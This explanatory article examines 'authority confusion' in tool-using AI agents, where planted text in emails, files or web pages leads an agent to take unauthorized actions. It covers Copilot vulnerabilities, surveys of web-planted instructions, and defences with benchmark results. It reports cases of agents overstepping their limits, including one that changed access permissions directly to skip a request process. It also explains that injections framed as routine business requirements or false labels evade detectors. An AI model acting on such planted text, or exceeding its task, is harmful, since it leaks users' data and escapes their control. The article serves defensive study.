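# Authority confusion in tool-using AI agents: when a suggested action is taken for an authorized one

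## How an AI agent turns what it reads into actions

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a mailbox, a file store, a web browser or a command line. The model proposes actions, and ordinary software carries them out. Companies use agents to answer customers, sort email, write code and move information between business systems. Much of this work requires the agent to read text written by strangers, such as web pages, incoming emails and submitted forms. This text can contain requests, and the agent may carry them out with the user's permissions even though neither the user nor any policy authorized them. Qin, Zhuang and colleagues named this failure authority confusion in *AIRGuard* (2026).

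### One request, step by step

Suppose a user tells an office agent, "find the Q3 report and email it to Alice". The agent's software gives the model this request, a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) and a list of the available tools. The model cannot open a drive or send a message itself. It produces text, which can include tool calls, each a structured request to run one tool with stated arguments. The first call here is a search of the company drive for the Q3 report. The software runs the search and adds the result to the text the model has already received. Anything that reaches the model in this way is called an observation. The model then processes the whole text again and produces its next call.

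The model gets the file's identifier from the drive search and Alice's address from a second call, to the staff directory. The search also returns a project note stored beside the report. According to the note, audit rules require a copy of the report to go to an address outside the company. The model then calls the email tool, which takes an attachment, a recipient and an optional field for copies. Leaving the copy field empty does what the user asked, while entering the outside address sends the report out of the company. Sending the email is a side effect because, unlike searching and reading, it changes something outside the conversation, and nobody can reliably undo it.

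The user gave neither the file's identifier nor Alice's address. The agent had to find both in its observations, so it could not have finished the job without acting on something it read. The outside address also came from its observations, in the same kind of text. The identifier and Alice's address complete the action the user requested, while the note adds a recipient she never mentioned. Qin and colleagues use a similar example, in which documentation controlled by an attacker labels an external web address as an "audit" endpoint. They argue that the label gives the agent no permission to send local reports there. They describe every proposed action by its type, target and expected effect. In the Q3 request, the note changes the target and the effect but not the type.

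The model has little to go on in telling these details apart, because the system prompt, user request and tool results reach it as one sequence of text. Developers put markers between the parts, and AI companies train models to give some parts more weight than others, but the markers are also text and the weighting is a learned tendency that can fail. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) traces the weakness to applications that join developer instructions and outside data "without a reliable mechanism to preserve the boundary". After the model writes a call, the software usually runs it if it is well formed, whether it contains Alice's address or an outside one, unless the developer has added a check or a request for confirmation.

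### Planted instructions and the confused deputy

Someone who knows how agents work can write the audit note on purpose. Indirect prompt injection means planting text in an observation to steer the agent that reads it. The attacker never talks to the agent and only needs to leave text where the agent will later look. Kai Greshake and colleagues described the attack in 2023, when most language models in public use did little more than answer questions. A planted instruction could then distort a summary or an answer. Khodayari and colleagues point out that when tools are attached, it can also trigger actions and expose sensitive information. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Adam Gavish (2026) adds that an attack may work without direct input from the user and warns that the problem can't be solved once and then left alone.

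Computer security calls a program in such an agent's position a confused deputy. Norm Hardy (1988) described the problem in *The Confused Deputy* with a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on its own use in a system directory called SYSX, so the operators gave it special permission to write there. SYSX also held the company's billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

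Hardy finds each of the obvious fixes inadequate. The compiler could refuse file names outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse names in SYSX, but someone with rightful access to that directory might want output there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but then programmers would have to change the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the operators added the licence.

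According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and had no way to keep them apart. Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler state which authority it was using. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and there were kinds of authority other than file access. Hardy preferred a capability, a single token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. A user with no right to the billing file would have had no such token to give the compiler, and supplying only the file's name would have had no effect.

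A confused deputy is a program that someone leads into using its legitimate powers on their behalf, though they lack those powers themselves. The office agent fits this description. It has the user's right to send company email, which the person who wrote the note may not have, and the note supplies an address much as the Tymshare user supplied a file name. In one respect, the agent is harder to repair than Hardy's compiler. The compiler wrote its statistics and its debugging output in different pieces of code, so a programmer could at least work out which authority each one needed. In an agent, the user's wishes and the stranger's text pass through the same model, and the resulting tool call has no reliable label of the authority behind it.

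A standard precaution is least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the authority its current task requires. For the Q3 request, this rules out access to payroll or the power to delete files. It helps less with the outside copy, because the leak uses the same power to send email that the task requires. An administrator could prevent the copy by limiting the agent to addresses inside the company, but then the agent couldn't send a quotation to a client when the user asks it to the next day. Qin and colleagues therefore ask what a task permits at the moment of each action, whereas many systems fix permissions in advance.

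### Measuring safety and usefulness together

Evaluating a defence requires at least two measurements, because an agent could avoid leaking a report by doing nothing at all. Attack success rate is the share of attacked tasks in which the attacker reaches their goal. Benign utility is the share of harmless tasks that the agent completes with the defence in place. Blocking every email would reduce the success rate of the Q3 attack to zero, but it would also prevent the agent from completing harmless tasks that require sending email.

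Both figures depend on what the experimenters count. If the model proposes the outside copy and a guard (software that checks a tool call before it runs) blocks it, the model has failed but the system as a whole has prevented the copy. The experimenters will record this as a successful attack if they count attempts, but not if they count executed effects.

Sample size also matters. When Qin and colleagues used the AgentTrap benchmark to test an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 without a defence, attacks succeeded in 33 of 91 malicious cases (36.3 percent). The benchmark also has 50 harmless tasks, so a single task changes benign utility by two percentage points. If none of 50 independent attacks succeeded, the true success rate could still be nearly 6 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. That calculation also assumes that future attacks resemble those in the test, but an attacker who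 can study the defence and rewrite the planted text has a strong incentive to make them different.

### A flaw in Microsoft Copilot Studio

In January 2026 Microsoft disclosed a flaw, CVE-2026-21520, in Copilot Studio, its product for building agents that work with a company's own data and tools. The flaw involved a form used to collect information on SharePoint, Microsoft's platform for shared documents. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that an attacker could use the form's input to trigger actions connected to the Copilot agent and have customer data sent to an email address the attacker controlled.

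Microsoft's entry in the public register of software flaws, MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), does not explain how the flaw works. Microsoft scored it 7.5 out of 10, with a high loss of confidentiality and no damage to data integrity. An attacker needed no account, and no victim had to click on anything. Two days after publication, CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, listed no exploitation of the flaw but considered an attack automatable.

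Microsoft classified the flaw as command injection, in which software fails to neutralize special characters that turn data into a command. The problem fits older categories like this one awkwardly. A programmer can neutralize a stray quotation mark before it reaches a database, but a sentence that asks an agent to send an email contains no special character to remove.

The security firm Capsule Security discovered the flaw, named it ShareLeak, and published its findings on 15 April 2026, the day the firm launched. Microsoft had already patched the flaw by then. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the severity as critical, but Microsoft rated it "high", one level lower. Microsoft's rating is safer to quote, because a new security firm gains from a dramatic first finding.

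Later research on Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant, describes a case even closer to the audit note. In December 2026, Cato AI Labs reported three flaws, each beginning with a malicious email. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft had patched them and that Cato knew of no affected customers. In passages quoted in TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, Cato says the assistant rejected a direct instruction but followed a version presented as a routine business requirement, and that it "treated the retrieved content as authority over its actions".

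### How common planted instructions are

Security researchers found the Copilot flaws by looking for them, so their findings don't show how much planted text an ordinary agent encounters. Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 telltale phrases. The search covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. After reviewing the matches to exclude tutorials and articles about the attack, they confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 285 hosts and 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million.

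The figure is a lower bound. A search for known phrases misses disguised wording and text in most languages other than English, and a site can show planted text to AI agents while serving a clean page to the archive's crawler. The search would probably have missed the audit note too, since it reads like a routine office message and contains none of the usual commands to disregard earlier instructions.

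Site operators themselves had placed about 81 percent of the instructions the researchers found in the Common Crawl sample, while visitors' comments and similar contributions accounted for under 2 percent. Adding pages from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, brought the total to 15,387 instructions, some with more than one aim. Of these, 8,894 were meant to disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce garbage. Another 4,093 were meant to protect personal data or copyrighted text from automated reuse, 3,096 to expose automated visitors, and only 13 to extract data. About 70 percent of the instructions were in parts of a web response that browsers never display, such as headers and comments in the code.

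Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether such instructions work by asking 13 models to summarize 100 of the pages in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. When given plain text, the models followed the planted instruction in 3.9 percent of runs, and the share reached 8 percent among small models. With the page's code left in, the share fell to 1.1 percent, partly because some pages were too long for some models to process. In six runs, a model identified the planted instruction as an attack but still followed it. The models were writing summaries and had no tools, so these rates don't show how often attacks would succeed against agents that send email. A determined attacker would also write more effective instructions than the ones tested, which were mostly blunt commands written by site owners.

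Google ran a similar search of Common Crawl and published the results in April 2026. Its analysts matched known phrases, had the company's Gemini model classify the candidates and reviewed the rest by hand. They too found mainly pranks, attempts to promote a business and attempts to keep AI systems away, with a small number of instructions meant to steal data or destroy files. Detections classed as malicious rose 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute numbers, so the rise could be a few pages or a great many. The analysts saw little sophistication in the attacks and expect their scale and quality to grow.

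Neither search could cover private mailboxes, company drives or web form submissions. An agent with access to customer data does much of its reading in these places, and both sets of Copilot flaws began there.

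## What authority confusion is and what it is not

Qin and colleagues define authority confusion as an agent treating attacker-influenced content as sufficient justification for an action with a side effect. In the Q3 request, an agent makes this error if it copies the report to the outside address because of the project note. An agent that only mentions the note to the user does not make this error, because nothing outside the conversation changes. An agent that emails Alice at the address in the staff directory also avoids it, because it relies on the user's request as well as the directory entry.

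### The definition in symbols

Qin and colleagues write the type, target and expected effect of an action as τ, y and e. For the outside copy, these are sending an email, the outside address and the report's leaving the company. H stands for everything the agent has observed so far, including the search results, the directory entry and the project note. The letter g stands for the task together with the protected policy, meaning rules from the company or the developer that a stranger can't edit. Authority confusion is the following step:

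Suggested(τ, y, e | H) → Justified(τ, y, e | g, H)

The vertical bar means "given", and the arrow marks the agent's mistaken inference. When its observations suggest an action, the agent proceeds as if the task and policy justified it. Qin and colleagues want the software around the agent to block any action with a side effect unless the task and policy justify it.

H appears on both sides because observations can affect whether an action is justified. The user gave only the name "Alice", so judging whether a particular address is the right target requires something like the directory. If the user says "send the report to Alice once it is marked final", a mark in the file helps justify the email. Observations can also remove a justification. If the agent learns that Alice left the company last week, the request no longer clearly covers sending her the report. But observations can't justify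 an action on their own, which is why g appears on the right. If they could, two users who gave different instructions to agents reading the same files would have authorized the same actions.

A rule also differs from a claim about a rule. If the company really requires an audit copy of every quarterly report, that rule is part of g and justifies sending the copy even though the user never mentioned it. The project note is only evidence that such a rule may exist. It could give the agent a good reason to look up the rule or ask the user, but not to send the report.

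The definition covers only attacks that work through the agent. Qin and colleagues assume an attacker who can plant content in anything the agent reads, including web pages, memory entries and downloaded scripts. They exclude attackers who alter the protected policy or run a tool without going through the agent. For example, the definition does not cover a thief who uses a stolen password to log in to the user's mailbox and send a report, because the agent is not involved.

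### Completing a task and enlarging it

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), a paper from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, names two ways an observation can shape an action. In runtime instantiation, the agent uses an observation to fill in a detail of an action the user has already authorized. In authority expansion, it uses an observation to add an action, target or effect the user has not authorized. In the Q3 request, using Alice's address is runtime instantiation, and adding the outside copy is authority expansion. An observation may supply objects, identifiers and facts that a task needs, but it can't by itself authorize new operations, recipients, permissions or external effects.

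The value alone is not enough to tell instantiation from expansion. The paper gives the example of the same email address appearing as contact information in one document and in a request to forward a report in another. Only the forwarding request proposes an action. The distinction depends just as much on what the user asked for. If she had asked the agent to send the Q3 report to the company's outside auditors, the auditors' correct address would complete her request.

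The paper also covers cases in which a user lets a document settle a detail within limits the user has set. For example, a user might ask the agent to send the report to the reviewer named in the project note. She has fixed the operation and the recipient's role, but the note determines the person. Whoever can edit the note can therefore choose who receives the report, and part of the authority for that choice comes from the user. The paper excludes the extreme case, in which a user tells the agent to carry out whatever instructions a document contains, because the user has then deliberately given the document's author control.

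### Correct details and plausible wording

Qin and colleagues draw two consequences from their definition. The first is that correct parameters don't make an action authorized. The outside address in the project note may be properly formed and belong to a working mailbox, and the agent may copy it exactly. The address would then pass checks for typing errors and for invented addresses, but those checks don't establish that the user wanted anyone there to have the report. The same holds for an accurate file path or account number.

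The second consequence is that plausible wording is not enough to authorize an action. Suppose a user asks an agent to install a software package, and the package's setup notes tell the agent to set a program to start whenever the computer does. The instruction reads like ordinary setup, but it gives the package a lasting presence on the machine that the user did not request. Qin and colleagues warn that an attacker can present such steps as compliance, auditing, debugging or the collection of usage data. If a sensible-sounding reason were enough, attackers would only need to supply one. Cato's attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot succeeded with wording of this kind.

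Both consequences limit what a successful check establishes. Even if a guard confirms an address or finds nothing suspicious in the surrounding text, it must still check whether the task includes that recipient.

### Jailbreaks, injections and provenance faults

Three related terms describe failures that often occur alongside authority confusion. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its training tells it to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. The harm is in the text, where a reader can usually recognize it. Qin and colleagues contrast jailbreaks with attacks on agents, in which each step may be an ordinary action, such as reading a file or sending a message, that would be harmless in another task.

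Prompt injection is the attacker's method. *SoK* (2026) divides a model's input into a system prompt, a user message and data. An attacker inserts text into the user message (direct injection) or the data (indirect injection) so that the model treats it as an instruction with high authority. The injection succeeds if the model's response violates the system prompt's rules or the user's intent. It can therefore succeed without any tool call, for example by making the model include a false sentence in a summary.

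Provenance is the record of where a value or instruction came from. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) separate it from the record of who has given authority to whom. They argue that software should check both records before each tool call. A mailbox appears in both because the agent needs permission to use it and reads strangers' text in it. A provenance fault occurs when a value in a tool call comes from a source that the policy does not allow for that use, for example when an email recipient comes from an unknown web page.

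The table applies these terms to variants of the Q3 request.

| Variant | Jailbreak? | Prompt injection? | Provenance fault? | Authority confusion? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user talks the model into writing a fraudulent email that it should refuse to write, and no tool runs | Yes | Only if the prompt overrides the developer's instructions | No | No | The harm is in the text, and nothing outside the conversation changes |
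| Planted text leads the agent to summarize falling Q3 sales as rising | No | Yes | No | No | The user receives a false summary, but the agent takes no action with a side effect |
| A planted note asks for a copy to an outsider, and the agent sends it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | The note adds a recipient, and the agent has no other grounds for including them |
| A planted contact list labels an outside address as the one for audit copies, without asking for anything, and the agent adds it | No | Disputed | Yes | Yes | A label can describe an address but can't give permission to use it |
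| A partner company's web page correctly gives Alice's address, and the agent uses it | No | No | Only if the policy bars web pages as a source of recipients | No | The user authorized an email to Alice, and the page supplies a detail |
| The staff directory lists two people called Alice, and the agent picks the wrong one | No | No | No | No, unless an attacker influenced the entry | The source is trustworthy, but the user did not authorize this recipient |
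| The user mentions a deadline, and the agent gives Alice access to the whole drive | No | No | No | No | The agent exceeds the task, but no attacker influenced it |

Jailbreaks and direct injections overlap because both can arrive in the user's own message. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) counts a jailbreak as an injection only if it imitates a source with more authority than the user, such as the system prompt. By that definition, a prompt that persuades the model through flattery would be a jailbreak but not an injection.

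David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, describes a case similar to the distorted summary, in which a job candidate hides text in a CV telling a system that scores applications to approve it for interview. The candidate may gain an interview even if the model calls no tool and a human arranges the meeting. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) sorts injections by whether they aim to change an agent's actions or only its arguments and outputs. A changed output counts as authority confusion only if an action with a side effect follows.

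Qin and colleagues don't keep to this boundary in their experiments. They describe all 91 malicious cases in AgentTrap as authority-confusion attacks, yet the cases include misinformation, tampering with output and attempts to bypass content safety. In one case, the attack succeeds when the agent compiles a ranking of suppliers from untrustworthy procurement documents and gives it to the user. A false ranking can do harm, but giving it to the user changes nothing outside the conversation. The benchmark's attack success rate therefore covers a wider range of failures than the definition does.

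### False labels and honest mistakes

Whether the mislabelled audit address is an injection depends on whether an injection must contain an instruction. The definition in *SoK* requires the model to treat the planted text as an instruction, and a line in a contact list doesn't ask for anything. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) points out that current defences also assume an injection contains an instruction. One detector adds a test instruction and raises an alarm if the outside text overrides it, so it misses text that contains only a false claim. But such claims don't always work. The paper cites an experiment by Thornton in which planted comments claiming that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-reviewing models.

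Authority confusion includes the mislabelled address whether or not anyone calls it an injection, because the definition covers content of any kind. This breadth is an advantage over definitions that require an instruction, but it creates a difficulty when the false address is for someone the user named. Suppose a planted contact list gives an outsider's address as Alice's. The user told the agent to email Alice, the agent looked her up, and a careful human assistant might have made the same mistake. Content from an attacker caused the email to reach a person the user never authorized, so the case seems to meet the definition. Yet the agent understood its task and had a false belief about an address, so it did not mistake a suggestion for permission. Calling the failure authority confusion is defensible if the agent should have known that strangers could edit the source it relied on. If it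 had no warning of this, "deception" describes the failure better.

Even a value from a trustworthy source can be one the user did not authorize. Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, consider a user who asks an agent to send a summary to her manager. The agent takes the legal team's address from the company directory. The company trusts the directory and nobody has planted anything in it, but the email goes to people the user did not choose. Ameur and colleagues call such a value trusted-but-unauthorized and trace it to outdated directories, old email threads or documents planted by an insider. Only the insider's document clearly fits Qin and colleagues' definition, since an outdated directory involves no attacker. The recipient is an authority-bearing argument, which determines whom or what a call reaches, so a single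 wrong entry can cause as much damage as an attack.

An agent can also exceed its task without any wrong value. Vivek Vuppala, who manages AI products for businesses, describes such a case in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* (2026). His team was testing an assistant that could file requests for access to company systems. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was the next day. The agent skipped the request and tried to change the permissions directly. This is one practitioner's anecdote, but it shows why sign-in records offer little help. The company knew who the tester was, but it had not authorized the assistant to grant access on the tester's behalf.

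*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* uses a broader category that includes both honest mistakes and attacks. It defines a violation as a call that the software executes even though the user's request and the legitimate steps taken so far do not permit it. A violation counts as a successful attack only if an untrusted observation induced the call. By this definition, the wrong Alice and the opened drive are violations but not attacks.

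Qin and colleagues leave unclear how far their category extends. Their formal definition refers to "attacker-influenced" content, but elsewhere they describe the failure as letting "untrusted" resources authorize side effects. The difference matters if an honest colleague misremembers the company's rules when writing the audit note, because the note is then untrusted but doesn't come from an attacker. The agent makes the same error in reasoning whether the note's author is honest or malicious, and it usually can't tell which. This favours the "untrusted" wording, although experiments on defences almost always use planted attacks.

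### Whether the concept is new

In 1988, Hardy described the confused deputy, a program that misuses its powers for someone else, and several recent papers place the failures of AI agents in the same family. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* compares the risk's structure to the confused deputy. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) uses Hardy's term in its subtitle. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources, treat prompt injection as a variant of the problem in which untrusted content borrows the user's authority, and they acknowledge that none of the security principles in their review is new. Qin and colleagues present authority confusion as distinct from jailbreaks, prompt injection and provenance. They credit the older principle of least privilege but don't cite Hardy.

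Rajani, Garg and Rezk made the older concept more precise in their 2016 paper, *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They gave what they believed was the first formal definition of a program free from confused deputy attacks. They modelled a small programming language in which every memory location has an owner, and a ranking of users determines who may write to it. Each program contains a gap into which an attacker can insert commands. A confused deputy attack occurs when the attacker uses a more privileged part of the program to write to a location that the attacker isn't allowed to write to.

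Rajani and colleagues compared freedom from confused deputy attacks with information-flow integrity, a stricter property that keeps untrusted data from influencing protected data. They proved that a program can have the first without the second, so untrusted data can have some influence without any misuse of authority. Qin and colleagues say that untrusted content may inform an agent but may not authorize its actions. This is much the same distinction, so that part of their idea is at least ten years old.

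The two concepts still differ. A confused deputy attack lets an attacker use a power that the deputy has and the attacker lacks, but authority confusion doesn't require this difference in privileges. Suppose a colleague wrote the audit note and could have opened the report and emailed it to the outsider herself. She gains no power by using the agent, but the agent still sends an email under its user's name that the user did not authorize. Conversely, Hardy's compiler wrote to the file it received, and the operating system let it. The compiler did not treat anything as a justification, whereas authority confusion applies to programs that interpret text and choose actions in response.

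That difference affects the remedies. In Rajani and colleagues' model, the list of owners settles who may write where, and a part of the program can declare that it is willing to act for someone else. An office agent often has only the user's sentence to go on, and that sentence doesn't list every permitted recipient. Rajani and colleagues also proved that capabilities, the remedy Hardy preferred, can't stop every confused deputy attack. Capabilities work best when the attacker names the target explicitly and can fail when the attacker designates it only implicitly. David C goes further and calls language models "inherently confusable", which is an expert's judgement about current models and not a proof. He argues that databases can keep instructions apart from data but a language model only predicts the next piece of text, so developers should limit the damage an attack can do and not expect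 to eliminate such attacks.

A second objection is that authority confusion is just successful prompt injection. Some definitions of injection come very close to describing authority confusion. According to *ToolFence* (2026), injection occurs when a model interprets text supplied as data as "a reason to change its subsequent tool calls or their arguments". *On Task, Off Track* (2026) makes authority part of its definition, under which untrusted content may inform and guide a task, but instructions in it can't by themselves authorize a departure from the task. Under either definition, researchers have little need for a new term when an agent carries out an instruction that an attacker planted.

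It is useful to distinguish prompt injection from authority confusion because they occur at different stages. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* assumes that an attacker has already changed a model's output, then examines whether the surrounding software executes the resulting call. The same injection can lead to a payment in one system and a blocked request in another.

Authority confusion is therefore only a modestly new idea. It is the confused deputy problem in programs that act on natural language, except that it also covers attackers who gain no extra privileges. Most attacks that fit the term are also indirect prompt injections, so Qin and colleagues overstate the difference when they call authority confusion a distinct failure mode. The term is most useful for the mislabelled address, which a search for planted instructions can miss, and for drawing attention to permission,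 since many defences examine only the wording or source of a text.

### What "justified" leaves open

The definition uses the word "justified" but includes no procedure for deciding when it applies. Suppose the agent emails Alice and receives an automatic reply with a request to send documents to her deputy while she is on leave. Forwarding the report to the deputy keeps the type of action and much of its effect but changes the target. One reader may say that the user wanted the report to reach Alice's office and the reply supplies a detail, while another may say that the user named one person and the reply adds a second. Both can accept the definition and still disagree about whether this is authority confusion.

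One answer is that a definition need not come with a test. Programmers can define correctness for a sorting program without having a method that detects every error in every such program. Similarly, "justified" can describe what a guard should aim for. Qin and colleagues' guard approximates this by comparing each call with the permissions in force and estimating the call's risk.

The definition also rules out some justifications but leaves others unsettled. Qin and colleagues treat a grant of authority as invalid if it is issued by a web page or a tool's output. A guard that applies this rule can reject the audit note as a source of permission by checking where the supposed permission came from, without a complete account of the user's wishes. It is still uncertain whether the user's own request, read sensibly, already covers the action.

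Ameur and colleagues make the judgement more explicit by requiring that the user's intent authorize the value of an authority-bearing argument and that the value's source be acceptable for that use. Their system records the user's intent as a list of permitted entities, such as recipients and file paths, and compares each proposed value with it. The comparison is largely mechanical, but a language model must first extract the list from the request, with the help of a directory that people maintain by hand. In the controlled tests the researchers supplied correct lists, so those results provide little evidence of how well a system can work out what a user meant.

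Benchmark designers similarly avoid the question by writing both the user's task and the attacker's goal, so they know in advance which actions should count as unauthorized. This is reasonable for cases like sending a copy of a confidential report to an outsider. Developers learn less from it about a request like the one from Alice's deputy, which has no agreed answer to score against.

### How to observe the failure

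"Treats as sufficient" attributes a reason to the agent, but an observer usually sees only the call that the software executed. The agent may have sent the outside copy because the model processed the note as if it came from the user. The model may instead have represented the note as a document and followed it anyway. The extra recipient may also have been a random error unrelated to the note. Ye and colleagues raise a similar problem with experiments that study only a model's output, which can't distinguish a model that misidentifies the source of a text from one that identifies it correctly but disregards its lower priority.

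*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* avoids the problem by leaving reasons out of its definition. An observer needs to establish that the software executed a call and that the user's task did not permit it. Neither requires access to the model's internal reasoning. To show that the note caused the call, experimenters can run the same task many times with and without the note. If the outside copy appears often with the note and never without it, random error is an unlikely explanation.

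Causation alone does not show a fault, though. The agent would also fail to email Alice if experimenters removed her directory entry, and using that entry is part of the task. According to the paper, knowing that an observation caused an action tells us where the action came from, but not whether the agent had authority to take it. The test for authority confusion therefore needs both the causal comparison and a separate judgement about authorization.

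Researchers can recover part of the missing reason by examining a model's internal activity. Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to estimate which role a model assigns to a piece of text, such as user or tool. They trained the probes on identical passages placed inside different role markers, so the wording could not reveal the role. They then tried 1,000 times to get an agent to send out a private file while it summarized a web page, varying the framing around the same planted request. The attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time in the group whose requests the probes scored as least like user text, and 70 percent of the time in the group scored as most like it.

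The result supports the idea that models often act on planted text because they represent it as coming from someone with authority. But the researchers were testing their own theory, and they used the probes on only four models, with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The probes also measure the apparent source of a text, while Qin and colleagues' definition concerns what the agent takes the text to justify. A model could correctly represent the audit note as the contents of a file and still send the copy because the request seemed reasonable, an error that a better sense of who wrote each passage would not correct.

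## The view that the model should learn whose instructions count

The most direct remedy for authority confusion would be to teach the model whose instructions count. In the Q3 request, the model is the only component that interprets the user's sentence, the directory entry and the project note together. A guard outside the model receives a proposed email with two recipients and has to infer what the user wanted, using either rules or a second model. If the model gave the user's request its proper weight, it would never propose sending a copy outside, and nobody would have to write rules about recipients in advance.

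Such a model would also be just as useful, which is hard to achieve with filters and fixed rules. *ToolFence* proposes a guard, but one of its examples illustrates the point. A user asks an agent to log in to a website, and the site emails the user a one-time code with an instruction to enter it on a confirmation page. The agent can't log in unless it follows that instruction, even though it comes from outside. A filter that strips instructions from incoming email would break the task, whereas a model that understands why the code arrived could continue. Better training could also prevent failures that involve no tool call, such as the false summary of Q3 sales, which a guard on tool calls wouldn't check.

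All of this depends on the model ranking its sources correctly, even when someone is trying to mislead it.

### Training a model to rank its sources

Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy in 2024. It ranks the system prompt above the user's messages, and the user's messages above tool results. The model is trained on examples that contain instructions at different levels. It learns to follow a lower-level instruction that fits the higher-level ones, and to answer as though the instruction were absent if it conflicts with them. Ye and colleagues describe tool results as content that a model should take into account but never obey. A training example built on the Q3 request would include the audit note among the search results, and the target answer would be an email to Alice alone.

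StruQ (short for "structured queries"), which Sizhe Chen and colleagues published the same year, adds a boundary that ordinary software maintains. A program puts the developer's prompt and the outside data into separate fields, divided by reserved markers, and deletes any imitation of those markers from the data. The researchers then train the model on examples with instructions planted in the data field, where the target answer responds only to the prompt field. A stranger can't forge the markers, but whether the model ignores instructions in the data field still depends on its training.

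SecAlign, from an overlapping team, trains on preferences. For each input x that contains a planted instruction, the researchers supply a good answer y⁺, which follows the legitimate instruction, and a bad answer y⁻, which follows the planted one. Training raises the ratio

P(y⁺ | x) / P(y⁻ | x)

above its value in the original model. StruQ's examples show the model only what to write, while SecAlign's also show what to avoid. The original experiments with these methods used models far weaker than the ones companies now connect to tools, so their success rates are mainly of historical interest.

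*ToolFence* objects that such training requires access to the model's weights and gives no guarantee about any particular tool call. A company that rents a closed model lacks that access, but the developer who owns the model has it. The lack of a guarantee is more serious, because if the model is the only defence and it proposes the outside copy, nothing stops the email from being sent.

### Marking and screening untrusted text

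Other methods change the text the model receives rather than the model itself. Spotlighting, a technique from Microsoft researchers, marks all outside text, for example by inserting a special character between the words, so its origin is visible throughout a long document and not only at the edges. A simpler technique repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Both work with closed models and require few resources, but they help only if the model responds to the marks or the reminder.

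A detector is a separate program, often another language model, that screens each observation before the agent reads it. Developers can add one without retraining anything. *ToolFence* points out that a strict detector throws away useful material when instructions and information are mixed together, while a lenient one lets through an attack that reads coherently. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* adds that a detector built on a language model has to process the same untrusted text as the agent, and that researchers have manipulated such detectors with planted text. Using a detector also departs from the idea that the agent's model should do the ranking itself. Companies often combine a detector with a model trained to do the ranking, which makes it harder to tell how much each contributed to published results.

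### What developers now report

The best recent figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5, released in July. The card reports that, among its agent safety tests, the largest gains over Opus 4.8 were in resistance to prompt injection. Anthropic ran most of the card's evaluations itself, including tests of coding, computer use and web browsing against attackers who adapt to the model.

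The security firm Gray Swan supplied an outside benchmark. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that with 15 attempts allowed, attacks succeeded 2.0 percent of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5 percent against Opus 4.8. *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), from thespacelab.tv, gives the same figures and adds that the benchmark used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. After 15 attempts, the rate was 2.6 percent for Anthropic's Mythos 5, 5.9 percent for its Sonnet 5 and 20.0 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Less than two months earlier, in June, Anthropic had described Mythos 5's result as the best so far on this benchmark.

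A single attempt succeeded against Opus 5 0.2 percent of the time. If every attempt had that chance independently, 15 attempts would succeed about 3 percent of the time, since 1 − 0.998¹⁵ ≈ 0.03. The reported rate for 15 attempts is lower, at 2.0 percent, which may mean that the successes cluster in a few weak scenarios. Even at 0.2 percent, an attacker who sent the same email to 1,000 agents could expect about two successes. The benchmark's percentages don't show whether a success required an executed tool call or only a proposed one.

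thespacelab.tv reports that attacks on Opus 5 in Anthropic's browser test had a success rate of 3.70 percent without added safeguards. With them, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. The safeguards are detectors that examine what the model reads and a separate classifier that reviews risky actions before they run. The zero is therefore a result for the whole system, although The Decoder's headline credits Opus 5 itself with possibly having solved the problem. The 3.70 percent is the better measure of what the model had learned. If the 129 scenarios were independent trials, the true success rate with safeguards could still be as high as 2.3 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

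Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test it covers. Anthropic ran its agent tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, so this comparison is between the models themselves. The company has since announced newer models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

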